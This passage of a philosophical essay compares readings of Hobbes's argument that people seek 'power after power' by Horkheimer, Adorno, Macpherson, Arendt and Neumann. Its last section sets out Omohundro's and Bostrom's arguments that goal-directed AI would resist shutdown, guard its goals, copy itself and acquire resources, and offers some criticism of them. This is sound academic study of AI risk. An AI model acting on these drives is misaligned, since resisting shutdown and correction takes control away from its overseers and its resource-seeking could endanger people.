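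Locke's four steps do not include self-preservation, and Horkheimer saw that this was a difficulty. He answered that a method that works for any purpose will in practice serve the purposes people already have, which in a competitive society are mostly their own interests. Locke's definition therefore provides procedures that serve self-interest and does not free reason from it.

This resembles the general-means argument, with reason instead of power as the thing that is useful whatever one wants. But a method that serves any purpose gives no special place to self-preservation unless people already care about that most. Horkheimer's evidence that they do comes from his account of society, so Locke's definition adds little to that evidence. Locke himself thought reason applied to ends too. In his *Second Treatise of Government* he says that reason teaches people not to harm one another's life,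 health, liberty or possessions.

*Leviathan* contains a better example of instrumental reason than the one Horkheimer took from Locke. In chapter 5 Hobbes says that reason is "nothing but reckoning," by which he means adding and subtracting the consequences of names. In chapter 8 he says that thoughts are to the desires "as scouts and spies," sent out to find the way to the things desired. Horkheimer would probably have quoted this neat description of instrumental reason if he had been working from *Leviathan* when he developed the idea.

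#### "Power for power's sake"

The wording closest to chapter 11 of *Leviathan* comes from the essay's discussion of Protestantism. Horkheimer argues that the Reformation trained people to control themselves for distant goals, which made them suitable workers for the new economy. Work for salvation became work "for work's sake, profit for profit's sake, power for power's sake."

The people Horkheimer describes want power without any further purpose, because religion and the economic system have trained them to keep working. He didn't need Hobbes for this idea, since the sociologist Max Weber had already traced the endless pursuit of profit to Protestant self-discipline in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905). The resemblance to "power after power" is misleading, because Hobbes's people want power to get something else or to protect what they have.

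A passage about gangsters is closer to the security argument. Horkheimer writes that "protection is the archetype of domination," because feudal lords, guilds and pimps have always both protected and exploited their clients. He says city gangs used to share the spoils and get by on small bribes. When police forces became more centralised, the gangs had to buy influence in large political organisations. This was so expensive that it was profitable only if they didn't have to share, so they were driven to unite. Horkheimer saw the same process in big business, and expected the struggle to grow into one for world conquest.

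Like Ruth and Tom, the gangs have to grow because it is no longer safe to stay small. But the pressure on them comes largely from rising costs, and Horkheimer presents it as a tendency of modern monopolies. He doesn't mention Hobbes here, although Hobbes also connected obedience with protection, saying in chapter 21 of *Leviathan* that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. Horkheimer's comparison makes that arrangement look like the one a gangster offers a shopkeeper.

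#### People without a future

Elsewhere in the essay Horkheimer describes people who have no future to plan for. Hobbes's argument would hardly apply to them, because he defined power as a present means to a future good, and they have little reason to accumulate it. According to Horkheimer, secure property used to give people a future. They could save, plan for their heirs, and think of themselves as the same person from one year to the next.

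Horkheimer thought monopolies and fascism had destroyed this kind of life. The individual now had to work in a team, follow orders and adapt to whatever task came next. Self-preservation, he writes, "has lost its 'self'." People in this position still try to survive each day, but they no longer provide for the future. Leaders continue to seek power, though he says they have as little autonomy as the people they control.

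He thought this could change. At the end of the essay he writes that reason has always concerned life in general as well as one's own existence, and that people can recognise injustice through it. In his view, the modern world is productive enough that people could do without the interests in self-preservation that still set them against each other.

#### The German version

Jean points out that Horkheimer added Hobbes's name when he turned the essay into German as *Vernunft und Selbsterhaltung* ("Reason and Self-Preservation"). The name appears in a sentence about Joseph de Maistre, a French opponent of the Revolution. In the English version, de Maistre "preaches forswearing reason for reason's sake." In the German version, he and Hobbes recommend, on grounds of reason, that people give up their own judgement for all time.

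In this essay, Horkheimer treats Hobbes as a theorist of obedience. The description is roughly fair. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes lists among the diseases of a state the belief that every private man may judge which actions are good and evil. But the phrase "for all time" goes too far, because Hobbes allows a subject to resist anyone who comes to kill him, and the subject has to judge for himself when that is happening.

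### What *Eclipse of Reason* changes

In *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer (1947) made the argument clearer by distinguishing two conceptions of reason. Subjective reason is the ability to find suitable means to a given end. People who recognise only this kind assume that an end is reasonable if it helps to preserve themselves or the community they depend on. Objective reason is an order in the world itself that shows what human beings ought to aim at. Plato believed in objective reason and tried to prove that someone who lives by it will also be happy.

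*Eclipse of Reason* is fairer to instrumental reason than the 1941 essay. Horkheimer now says that subjective and objective reason both existed from the start, and that subjective reason did good by dissolving superstition. He objects to treating it as the whole of reason, and uses democracy as his example. Suppose powerful economic groups decide that a dictatorship would serve them better, and they have a real chance of setting one up. Someone who accepts only subjective reason has only one rational objection, which is that the attempt might endanger the groups' own interests. If it would not, Horkheimer says that, on this view, they would be foolish not to try.

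Hobbes had dealt with almost the same case in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*. A character he calls the Fool argues that it can be reasonable to break an agreement, or even to seize a kingdom, if one gains by it. Hobbes replies that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and that if he does, he teaches others to overthrow him in the same way. He adds that a man known to break agreements can't count on anyone to protect him. These replies all appeal to the Fool's own safety, so they are good replies if the danger is real but would have no force against someone who could be sure of getting away with it. Hobbes's answer therefore illustrates Horkheimer's point.

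However, Horkheimer again names Locke when he describes where subjective reason comes from. He refers to English thinkers "since the days of John Locke," which would leave Hobbes out.

The book also gives a different account of what people must do to preserve themselves. In a passage reproduced on For Work / Against Work, a website about the meaning of work, Horkheimer says that the individual can survive only by adjusting to what the system needs to preserve itself. In another passage, quoted in a Goodreads review and taken from the chapter "The Revolt of Nature," he writes that man has been "stripped of all aims except self-preservation" and tries to make everything within reach serve that aim.

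Hobbes's people have many aims, but on Horkheimer's account all of them except survival have disappeared. The general-means argument depends on the same means serving a variety of ends, so it explains nothing about people who want only to survive.

In the lecture *Reason Against Itself*, Horkheimer says that reason can still recover, but only if it can explain how it became a mere instrument of self-preservation.

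### Hobbes among the "somber writers"

In *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), Horkheimer and Adorno tried to explain why humanity was "sinking into a new kind of barbarism" after centuries of scientific progress. They used "enlightenment" for every advance in thought that aims to free people from fear and make them masters of the world, not only for eighteenth-century philosophy. In the opening chapter, *The Concept of Enlightenment*, they say that in enlightened thinking, anything that cannot be calculated or used is suspect.

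In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, Horkheimer and Adorno take their motto for self-preservation from Spinoza rather than Hobbes: "the endeavor of preserving oneself is the first and only basis of virtue." They call this the true maxim of all Western civilization, on which bourgeois thinkers agree despite their religious and philosophical differences.

Hobbes appears later, in a chapter on Kant, Nietzsche and the Marquis de Sade, who wrote violent erotic novels. Horkheimer and Adorno argue that purely calculating reason provides no grounds for condemning even murder, because it provides no basis for judging ends. They first mention Hobbes and Machiavelli in a sentence about rulers who conspire against their peoples. They say that enlightened thinkers since those two have been willing to serve any authority strong enough to make itself obeyed.

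The second mention is more respectful. Once reason can no longer rank people's desires, self-preservation seems to be the most plausible rule for action, and a free economy lets everyone follow it. The somber writers Machiavelli, Hobbes and Mandeville spoke up for egoism and so, according to Horkheimer and Adorno, "recognized society as the destructive principle." They denied that private interests would fit together harmoniously before later thinkers taught that they would. Jean takes these later thinkers to be economists such as Adam Smith.

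Horkheimer and Adorno say that self-preservation already dominates "the form of the system in any case," meaning that enlightened thinking was designed to serve it from the start. They do not use the general-means argument here, which is that even if reason cannot say which desires are best, there is still a reason to stay alive, because a dead man cannot satisfy any of his desires.

The English translation makes Hobbes sound more critical of bourgeois society than the German does. In English, the somber writers "exposed" the bourgeois order as a horror that swallows both society and the individual, but Jean notes that the German verb is *priesen*, which means "praised." The German wording fits better with the earlier sentence about conspiring rulers. Horkheimer and Adorno seem to have admired Hobbes for describing bourgeois society without illusions, but to have thought that he approved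 of it.

Jean's main objection is that Horkheimer and Adorno reverse Hobbes's argument. They claim he recognised that society destroys people, whereas in *Leviathan* life without a state destroys people and the state saves them. Jean suggests that they read Hobbes through Freud, who taught that civilization requires people to renounce their instincts, and that on this reading leaving the state of nature is itself a kind of injury.

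Jean's is clearly the better account of what Hobbes meant. Hobbes's subjects give up the right to do whatever they like in exchange for safety, trade and leisure. Franz Neumann, Horkheimer's colleague at the institute, also thought that Hobbes's state had little in common with the Nazi regime. Horkheimer and Adorno can be partly defended if "society" means economic competition, since the quarrels of chapter 13 do resemble that. But Hobbes would then have shown only that competition destroys people when nobody governs them, not that the bourgeois order as a whole does.

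### How self-preservation becomes self-destruction

Horkheimer and Adorno set out their best-known argument about self-preservation in a chapter on Homer's *Odyssey*, where they don't mention Hobbes. In order, the steps are:

1. People are weaker than the natural forces around them, so they have to master those forces in order to survive.
2. Mastering nature takes self-control. People have to suppress their impulses, concentrate, and put off pleasure.
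3. The impulses they suppress belong to the living being they are trying to preserve.
4. Once people no longer think of themselves as part of nature, they lose sight of what they were staying alive for.
5. Control, which began as a means, becomes an end in itself.
6. Self-preservation therefore "destroys the very thing which is to be preserved."

Horkheimer and Adorno's most famous illustration is the story of the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Odysseus stops his men's ears with wax and has them row past while he listens, tied to the mast. Everyone survives, but the men never hear the song, and Odysseus can't act on what he hears. They see in this the later division between workers, who must keep their minds on the job, and owners, who can enjoy art only as long as it changes nothing.

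The argument is weakest in the move from the third step to the last. Odysseus has lost something, but he is alive and on his way home. "Preserving oneself" means staying alive at the start of the argument, but keeping one's capacity for happiness by the end. Sacrificing that capacity to stay alive may be a bad choice, but it is not a contradiction.

One could reply that people want more than to stay alive. Hobbes would agree, since he speaks of the means "to live well." But people can protect their lives in ways that use up what they were living for. Ruth could live on 10 units of grain, but by the time she is growing 50 to keep up with Tom, she may have no evenings left. How much she loses depends on how much work the extra grain takes. If it took an extra hour a week, she would lose very little.

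Horkheimer and Adorno go further, writing that all who renounce something "give away more of their life than is given back to them." This is false as a general rule, since a man who gives up drinking may gain thirty years of life. They do add that the process takes place within a "wrong society," in which everyone is cheated, and that a better society would no longer need renunciation. This makes the claim easier to believe, but it places the fault in the society rather than in renunciation itself. If the oarsmen lose by their self-control because Odysseus gets the benefit, the problem is how the crew divides the work and the rewards, and self-preservation would not have to destroy anything if the division were fairer.

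The fourth and fifth steps do happen. A miser starts saving to be comfortable, then gives up comfort to keep saving. But people can also control themselves without forgetting why, as an athlete does before a race. Horkheimer and Adorno say that self-mastery "practically always" destroys the person it is supposed to serve, but their only evidence that this happens so often is their reading of Homer and of modern society.

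#### The political version

The passage about the somber writers contains a second, stronger argument for the same conclusion. Once a small number of private groups control the economy, self-preservation means a struggle for power for the people at the top and "adaptation to injustice at any price" for everybody else.

A clerk may keep quiet about his employer's crimes because he would lose his post if he spoke. His silence is prudent, and so is that of every other clerk in the country. Together, they allow the regime to carry on, and it eventually sends them all to a war in which most of them die. Their attempts to preserve themselves thus helped bring about most of their deaths, and "preserve" has the same meaning throughout the example.

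Hobbes had described this kind of trap, which Gauthier called a race in which most are overcome. Hobbes thought the harm comes from people arming against each other, and that a common power can stop it. For Horkheimer and Adorno, the common power itself does the harm, and it can do so because people submit.

The political version shows that self-preservation can defeat itself under certain institutions, but not that it must do so everywhere. A clerk in a country with independent courts and several possible employers can report a crime and still keep his livelihood. Horkheimer and Adorno were writing during the Second World War and had good reason to think about countries without such protections, but their wording often suggests that a country with them is only an earlier stage of one without them.

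#### From the market to Homer

In 1936, Horkheimer connected the doctrine of self-preservation with the bourgeois individual of early modern Europe. He and Adorno also change this explanation in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* by using the *Odyssey*, which they call one of the earliest documents of "bourgeois Western civilization." They list the slave-owner as an early form of the bourgeois.

If Odysseus was already bourgeois, then market competition between private owners can't be the main explanation of the bourgeois outlook. Horkheimer and Adorno instead explain it by the effort to master nature, which is as old as civilization. This makes Hobbes much less important. He had helped to work a new idea into a system in the 1936 essay, but in the later book he was putting into words something that people had practised for more than two thousand years, so Horkheimer and Adorno had no reason to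 treat him as its source.

### What Horkheimer took over from Hobbes

Horkheimer agreed with Hobbes that private interests do not naturally fit together, and valued him for saying so before others claimed the opposite. Like Hobbes, he also thought that people who are only trying to survive can end up destroying one another. He could have learned this from *Leviathan* or, equally, from Marxist accounts of economic crises, in which every firm cuts wages to stay in business and all of them lose their customers.

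In much of the rest of his account, Horkheimer asks why bourgeois philosophers believed what they did. When he writes that self-preservation is the law of every thing, he is reporting what he thinks they believed. He treats eternal natural laws and the duty to give up one's own judgement the same way. He names Hobbes in connection with all three because he thinks Hobbes's ideas reveal something about Hobbes's society, not because he agrees with them.

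Horkheimer does not quote or paraphrase Hobbes's "power after power" sentence in *The End of Reason*, in the first part of *Egoism and the Freedom Movement*, or in the definition of subjective reason that opens *Eclipse of Reason*. He and Adorno also do not use it in the passages of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* that name Hobbes or discuss Spinoza's maxim or the sacrifices of Odysseus. Horkheimer's 1930 book, *Beginnings of the Bourgeois Philosophy of History*, is the most likely place for a quotation, because Hobbes is a central figure in its chapter on natural law. A quotation there would prove that Horkheimer had noticed the sentence, but his writing of the 1940s gives other reasons for the pursuit of power.

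Horkheimer and Adorno come closest to Hobbes's "cannot assure" in their chapter on Odysseus, where they write that power in a class society always suffers from a "gnawing consciousness" of its own powerlessness against both nature and the many people it rules. Hobbes would have recognised this worry, but he would have expected the ruler to respond by getting more power. Horkheimer and Adorno's ruler instead becomes sober and cunning and learns to adapt to forces stronger than he is.

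Hobbes and Horkheimer also disagree about whether people could ever stop worrying about self-preservation. Hobbes thought that a strong government could relieve subjects of much of this worry, but that kings would still have to watch their neighbours. Horkheimer hoped for a society in which nobody would need to compete for survival. In 1941, with much of Europe under Nazi rule, he wrote that nothing was left "but barbarism or freedom."

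## Whether Hobbes described all people or a market society

Horkheimer believed that bourgeois philosophers had mistaken the habits of a competitive society for laws of nature. That charge applies to the "power after power" argument only if the people in it belong to such a society. Horkheimer never tried to prove that they do, but the Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson did in *The Political Theory of Possessive Individualism* (1962). Hobbes reasons from some people's unlimited desire for power to everyone's pursuit of it. Macpherson argued that this step works only if Hobbes assumes a society in which people can buy the use of one another's powers.

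### Macpherson's missing step

Macpherson held that the people in Hobbes's state of nature are civilised, even though they have no government. He wrote that Hobbes "has set aside law, but not the socially acquired behaviour and desires of men" (quoted in Berlin, 1964, *Hobbes, Locke and Professor Macpherson*). Macpherson argued that these people would feel the lack of trade, science and literature, which they could not miss if they had never known them. Hobbes also tells his readers to check his psychology by looking into themselves, and Macpherson took this to mean that Hobbes was describing his contemporaries.

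His main argument is about chapters 10 and 11 of *Leviathan*, which come before the state of nature. Macpherson took them to describe people living together under laws. The argument has six steps:

1. Everyone wants some power, because everyone has future desires to satisfy.
2. Some people want more and more power, but others would be content with a moderate amount.
3. Hobbes nevertheless concludes that all mankind seeks power after power.
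4. This follows only if each person's power gets in the way of everyone else's, so that moderate people must compete to keep what they have.
5. Ambitious people can put that pressure on everyone, without breaking the law, only where labour is for sale.
6. Hobbes must therefore have been assuming a society of that kind.

Hobbes does not state the fourth step in *Leviathan*. Macpherson knew that crediting a writer with an unstated assumption is risky, and he set three conditions for doing so. *C.B. Macpherson's "Hobbes"* (Carmichael, 1983) lists them: the assumption must be common enough for the writer to take it for granted, it must fill a gap in his argument, and he must use it somewhere else. To meet the last condition, Macpherson cited *The Elements of Law*, where Hobbes defines power as the excess of one man's power over another's.

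The fifth step depends on Macpherson's three models of society. In a customary or status society, custom or authority decides what work people do and what they get for it. In the passage that *Powrót Hobbesa* translates into Polish, Macpherson says that this model covers ancient empires, feudal societies and tribes. In a simple market society, people sell what they produce, but everyone has enough land or tools to make a living without working for anyone else. Macpherson did not claim that this model described any real society. He used it mainly to show what is distinctive about the third model, the possessive market society, in which land and labour are also for sale.

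Suppose a magistrate has stopped Ruth and Tom, the two neighbours with the grain, from robbing each other. In a customary village, each has a strip of land for life and cannot sell it, so Tom can ignore Ruth however ambitious she is. In a simple market society, she can work longer hours but cannot hire anyone, and Tom can still live on his own grain. In a possessive market society, she can hire twenty labourers, undersell him, and buy his land when he falls into debt. Tom wanted only 10 units of grain, but now he has to expand too or end up working for her, even though nobody has broken the law.

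Macpherson had good evidence that Hobbes knew about a market society. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that a man's value is his price, meaning what others would give for the use of his power, and that the buyer sets it. In chapter 24, he calls labour a commodity like any other. Macpherson also estimated that nearly half the men in seventeenth-century England worked full time for wages.

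### Whether the argument needs a market

Carmichael notices that Macpherson's claim gets stronger. Macpherson first says only that the market model supports the missing step, but a few pages later he says that Hobbes "must be assuming" that model. The weaker claim is easy to accept, since a labour market clearly can force moderate people to compete, but the stronger claim is false if anything else can force them to compete.

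The fear of robbery and murder in chapter 13 can drive people to seek more power even if nobody buys or sells anything. Berlin gives the example of two neighbors who want the same roots to eat or the same cave to sleep in. He goes too far when he adds that Robinson Crusoe could suffer just as much from a restless desire for power, because Crusoe would have no rival until somebody else came to the island.

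Macpherson answered that the state of nature could not have persuaded Hobbes's readers by itself, so Hobbes first had to show them that people in their own society behaved competitively. He has a point, because chapter 11 is about all mankind and most people live under some government. But Hobbes's everyday evidence, the armed travellers and locked chests, is about fear of thieves. Theft can occur without a labour market, and magistrates in Hobbes's England were not very good at catching thieves.

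Hobbes also gives examples from societies with little or no market. In chapter 13 he says that people in many parts of America have no government beyond small families. Chapter 17 fits Macpherson's reading even less well. Hobbes says there that wherever people have lived in small families, they have robbed one another and thought it honourable, and that cities and kingdoms now enlarge their dominions in the same way "for their own security." He therefore applies the security argument both to families who lived before there were states and to the states of his own day.

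Carmichael also argued that Macpherson's market society and his fourth step contradict each other. In a society with effective laws, people's powers oppose each other only in limited ways, and the opposition becomes universal when the laws fail. On Ruth's farm, for example, the twenty labourers may quarrel with her over wages, but they all lose their jobs if the harvest fails, so their powers do not simply cancel out hers.

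Macpherson replied the same year in *Leviathan Restored* (1983), insisting that Hobbes could not have defined power as an excess unless he thought every man's power opposed every other's. Carmichael had also objected that Hobbes, in the passage about a man's price, speaks of what "would be given" for his power, which does not imply that anyone actually pays. Macpherson answered that things have prices only if people buy and sell them.

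Hobbes's own example suggests that Carmichael was right. Hobbes says that an able commander is worth a great deal in war and much less in peacetime. A tribe under attack would greatly value a good war leader even if nobody in it had ever worked for wages. Hobbes used the language of buying and selling to explain that a man's value depends on how much other people need him, which can be true in any society. He may have found that language natural because the people around him bought and sold so much.

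In a brief rejoinder, *Reply*, Carmichael (1983) observed that Macpherson seemed to have changed his argument. Macpherson had originally claimed that the opposition of everyone's powers required a market society, but now he claimed to find the market society directly in what Hobbes says about valuing and honouring people. If so, the missing step no longer matters much, and the dispute is about what Hobbes meant by honour.

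### The England Hobbes knew

The historian Keith Thomas examined Hobbes's social background in "The Social Origins of Hobbes's Political Thought" (1965). In a passage that Minogue quotes in *Parts and Wholes*, Thomas says that "bourgeois" does not easily fit any section of seventeenth-century English society. Writers who use the word usually have to count some of the gentry, landowners below the rank of nobles, as bourgeois, which makes it hard to say where the bourgeoisie stops and the aristocracy begins. Hobbes spent much of his life as a tutor and secretary in the household of the Cavendish family, earls of Devonshire.

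Berlin doubted that England had become a market society by the time Hobbes was young. Macpherson had taken the many laws restricting trade as a sign of how strong the market already was, since governments would not restrain something that did not exist. Berlin pointed out that medieval governments restricted trade too. He thought religious violence was a more likely source of Hobbes's fears. Religious assassins had killed two powerful leaders, William the Silent, who led the Dutch revolt, and Henry IV of France. Their deaths fit Hobbes's claim in chapter 13 that the weakest can kill the strongest.

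Much of what Hobbes says about honour also suits an aristocratic society better than a commercial one. Chapter 10 discusses coats of arms and the origin of titles such as duke and earl. It distinguishes a man's worth, which other people set, from his dignity, which is the value the state gives him through offices and titles. In chapter 11, Hobbes says that people resent large favours from an equal but are glad to receive them from someone they accept as their superior. Such differences in rank matter to a nobleman's secretary but not to a shopkeeper dealing with a customer. In chapter 15, Hobbes praises a rare "gallantness of courage" in those who would be ashamed to owe their comfort to a broken promise. Minogue reports that the philosopher Michael Oakeshott connected this passage with Hobbes's friend Sidney Godolphin, a royalist who died in the civil war.

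Macpherson could reply that honour is itself a kind of price, because chapter 10 says that to value a man highly is to honour him. This works well for reputation but less well for titles, since the sovereign can grant those without considering what anyone would pay. The kings in chapter 11 are a worse problem for Macpherson. They are Hobbes's first illustration of why people cannot keep their power without getting more, but they do not compete for customers or need to sell their labour.

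A defender of Macpherson could say that a model does not have to match every detail. Euchner (1971), in *Hobbes und kein Ende?*, says that although people often call Macpherson a neo-Marxist, his method is closer to Max Weber's. Weber built "ideal types", simplified pictures that exaggerate certain features of a society to explain them. Seventeenth-century England could resemble the possessive market society in important ways without being one. Minogue accepts something like this when he says that Thomas cannot quite refute such an abstract analysis. But an ideal type of England can only help to explain why Hobbes noticed what he did. To show that Hobbes's conclusion requires a market, Macpherson had to rule out the alternatives, including some that Hobbes himself had supplied.

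Hobbes's history of the civil war, *Behemoth*, contains the best evidence on both sides. One speaker says that merchants' only glory is to grow very rich by buying and selling. When the other remarks that merchants give work to the poor, the first answers that they do it by "making poor people sell their labour to them at their own prices." Hobbes therefore understood the labour market quite well, including the imbalance between employers and workers that Marxists later emphasised. But he had little affection for the people who profited from it and blamed them for helping the rebellion, so if he was the philosopher of the bourgeoisie, he did not intend to be.

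### Arendt on capital and power

The political theorist Hannah Arendt had connected Hobbes with capitalism in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), eleven years before Macpherson's book and by a different argument. She wanted to explain the imperialism of the late nineteenth century. She began with the fact that an owner who only uses his property will either use it up or die first. She thought the bourgeoisie had instead come to treat wealth as a process of getting wealthier, which has no natural end. This process eventually outgrows the country where it started.

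European investors had more money than they could invest profitably at home, so they sent it abroad, where many of them lost it to swindlers. They then asked their governments to protect their investments. The governments sent soldiers and police, and the state's power grew along with the property it had to protect. Arendt concluded that endless accumulation of property "must be based on a never-ending accumulation of power," and credited Hobbes with seeing this. She expected the process to end in destruction because the earth is finite, and a state that had conquered everyone else and could not "annex the planets" would consume itself.

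Arendt quotes the phrase "power after power" and most of the "cannot assure" sentence, so she keeps much closer to Hobbes's wording than Horkheimer does. But she makes three changes to his argument:

- **What power is.** Arendt says that power, for Hobbes, is control that lets a person fix prices to his own advantage. Hobbes's definition is much wider, and takes in friends and even good looks.
- **Why people need more of it.** She introduces the "cannot assure" sentence with the words "Granted the fundamental dynamism of the new social class." Hobbes does not mention a class. His moderate man needs more power because of what other people might do to him.
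- **Which comes first.** Hobbes argues from human beings to the state they need. Arendt says that he really worked in the other direction, designing a human being who would suit the state that the bourgeoisie needed.

The last change makes her reading difficult to test, because whatever Hobbes says about human nature becomes a description of how bourgeois people ought to be. Some of her quotations also look different in context. She treats his claim that private and public interest are the same as a principle of his whole theory, but in chapter 19 he makes it about monarchies, arguing that a king is rich and strong only if his subjects are. And in chapter 29, Hobbes lists an "insatiable appetite" for enlarging dominion among the diseases that kill states, so he is unlikely to have thought that a healthy state depended on expansion.

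Arendt's reading of Hobbes is better supported on relations between states, since he did think that kings have to keep preparing for war. But she adds her own reason for conquest, that a community held together only by power will decay if it is ever completely secure. Hobbes worried about rebellion, but he thought that good laws and public teaching could prevent it without conquest.

Von Redecker (2022), in *Authoritarian Accumulation*, collects harsh verdicts on this reading, including "crude analysis" and "biased, inconsistent and ad hoc." She admits that Arendt writes as though Hobbes's civil war had never ended, since Arendt's bourgeois keep scrambling for power under a government that is supposed to have stopped them. Von Redecker defends this up to a point, because Hobbes's subjects still have the same desires and only the law holds them back. She also answers the objection that there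 was no bourgeoisie yet by pointing out that Arendt defined the class by its attitude to property, so it could include aristocrats who enclosed common land and farmed it for profit. This makes "bourgeois" a better description of Hobbes's England, but chapter 11 does not mention enclosures.

Horkheimer's 1936 essay comes close to Hobbes's reason for seeking power but doesn't quote the "power after power" sentence, whereas Arendt quotes it and substitutes a different reason. Her book is therefore good evidence that a twentieth-century critic of capitalism had read chapter 11 and thought it important, but it doesn't show that Horkheimer had.

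### Neumann's dissent

Franz Neumann, a lawyer at Horkheimer's institute, sharply distinguished Hobbes from fascism. He called his study of Nazi Germany *Behemoth* (1942), after Hobbes's history of the civil war. In Jewish tradition, Behemoth is a land monster and Leviathan a sea monster. Hobbes used Leviathan as a name for a state and Behemoth for the collapse of one, and Neumann thought the Nazis belonged with Behemoth. In a note on the title, which Pauler quotes, he says that National Socialism is, or is becoming, "a non-state, a chaos, a rule of lawlessness and anarchy."

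The Leviathan, by contrast, was a real state. Jean quotes Neumann's remark that although it swallows society, it "does not swallow all of it." Hobbes based the sovereign's power on people's consent and gave them reasons for consenting, which Neumann thought incompatible with a system that sacrifices the individual completely. He described the arrangement as a bargain in which the sovereign has to keep order so that subjects can buy and sell, choose where to live and what to eat, and bring up their children as they think best. If the sovereign fails, he loses his position.

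Jean corrects Neumann on one point. Hobbes's subjects make their agreement with each other, not with the sovereign, so he cannot break it. Jean bases the sovereign's duty on gratitude instead, because the sovereign received his power as a gift and ought not to make the givers regret it. In practice Neumann was not far wrong, because a Hobbesian ruler who let his country fall into chaos could no longer protect his subjects, and they would owe him nothing even if he had broken no promise.

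Neumann and Jean also disagree with Horkheimer about reason. Neumann argued in 1937 that Hobbes's state rests on a law of nature that expresses reason as well as will, because its purpose is to preserve human life. In a later essay, he added that natural law doctrines treat people as rational and therefore essentially equal. Jean concludes that reason in Hobbes is universal and objective, and so more than a tool for rulers.

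For Hobbes, reason is certainly more than a tool for rulers. His laws of nature are meant to keep everyone alive, and in chapter 30 he says that the people's safety includes "all other contentments of life" that they can lawfully get for themselves. But reason can serve everyone and still be instrumental. Hobbes tells people to accept each other as equals even if nature has made them unequal, because people who think themselves equal will not make peace on any other terms. He recommends equality here as a means to peace. Neumann was right that this is very different from Nazi rule, but Hobbes still does not use reason to judge ends in the way Horkheimer wanted.

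The Marxist philosopher Karl Korsch (1942) disliked Neumann's title. He pointed out that in the old stories Behemoth is no worse a plague than Leviathan, and both will rule until the day of judgement. He worried that contrasting the two would encourage people to see the society before Hitler as wholly good, and not to ask how far it had prepared the way for him. This is a fair warning about German history, but it does not affect Neumann's reading of Hobbes, since a real state with laws could still have produced the conditions that later destroyed it.

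Like Macpherson, Neumann noticed that Hobbes's subjects are free to buy and sell, but he did not conclude that Hobbes was writing only about people who do. The freedoms he lists include choosing one's own diet, which people wanted long before they earned wages.

### How much depends on the kind of society

The general-means argument assumes only that people have plans and some means of carrying them out, so it does not depend on a market. The useful means do vary with circumstances. A hunter with nowhere to spend money has little use for it, but he will still want allies and a good bow.

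The security argument depends much more on society, though not in the way Macpherson thought. It depends on whether other people can take what a moderate person has and whether anyone will stop them.

| Setting | What a moderate person has to fear | Whether he can safely stop seeking power |
|---|---|---|
| Small families without a government | Raids by other families | No |
| A village where custom assigns the land and a lord enforces it | Mainly the lord | Usually, if the lord keeps to the custom |
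| A market society with good courts | Losing his living to competitors | Often not, though he is unlikely to lose his life |
| Kings with strong neighbours | Invasion | No |

The first and last settings are Hobbes's own, and neither needs a labour market. The third is Macpherson's, and it adds to Hobbes by explaining how the race for power could continue after a government has ended violence. The second supports Macpherson on a smaller point. If custom can protect moderate people, "all mankind" is too strong, and Hobbes should have said that people seek more power wherever nothing reliable protects what they have. Feudal villages and market towns can each have or lack that protection.

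Horkheimer's account of why bourgeois philosophers were so interested in self-preservation could still be correct. Merchants may well have liked Hobbes's picture of human beings because they recognised themselves in it. But some two thousand years earlier, Thucydides, whom Hobbes translated and whom Berlin mentions among his sources, had described people seeking power out of fear. Hobbes therefore did not need a market society to make his argument, though one may have made it more persuasive to his readers.

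## The argument that AI agents with different goals will seek power

Writers on AI risk start with a machine that has some goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it, rather than with human nature or markets. They ask what such a machine would do whatever its goal was. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that it would seek power, and later researchers turned the argument into theorems. Philosophers now dispute both versions, partly because power can be useful to an agent without being worth the effort and risk of getting it.

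### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk from March 2008, takes the example of a robot that only plays chess. The reasoning has seven steps:

1. An intelligent system has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it.
2. A powerful enough system can rewrite its own software. A better algorithm helps it from then on, so it has a strong reason to improve itself.
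3. A careless change could alter its goal and spoil everything it did afterwards, so it has to work out exactly what its goal is and protect it.
4. A system with inconsistent preferences can lose resources and get nothing in return, so a self-improving system will remove the inconsistencies.
5. It will then behave like the rational agent of economic theory, which gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest utility on average.
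6. The robot plays no more chess once someone switches it off, so it will try to prevent that.
7. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it will try to get more of them.

Omohundro illustrates the fourth step with someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever without getting anywhere better. Competitors can make money from such people, so Omohundro thinks markets push agents towards consistency, as evolution does. But competitors exploit only the faults they find, while a machine that inspects its own program could remove faults that nobody has exploited yet.

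Tarsney is sceptical of arguments that optimisation will turn every agent into a maximiser of expected utility. But the last two steps don't require agents to be maximisers, since a robot with a few inconsistent preferences still can't play chess while it is switched off.

The seventh step is weaker than the sixth. More computing power would help the robot, but if it has one minute to make a move, it should not spend that minute trying to buy a computer. Omohundro also says that the robot has no particular reason to care whom it hurts to get resources. That is true of a robot that cares only about chess, but not of one whose goals include leaving people unharmed.

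Omohundro's later *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot could use money for chess books and tutors. It could also protect itself by making copies and spreading them out, so that losing one would matter less. It would still want to survive, because it could be more certain of its own commitment to its goal than of its copies' commitment.

### Bostrom's list of useful means

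Bostrom treats self-improvement as one of five means that would help with a wide range of final goals, instead of as the start of the argument. The five are staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of a brilliant machine that wants only to dance the Macarena. If the thesis is true, people can't infer a machine's final goal from its intelligence, but Bostrom thought they could still predict many of the means it would choose.

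In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Gallow reports that Bostrom thought it would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats. Humans might be threats, and they are made of matter that the machine could use as a resource.

Exceptions are easy to think of. Gallow imagines a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to develop new technology would delay the delivery. One such case does not refute Bostrom, who claimed only that the means on his list help with many goals in many situations. But we cannot determine how many goals and situations by listing examples.

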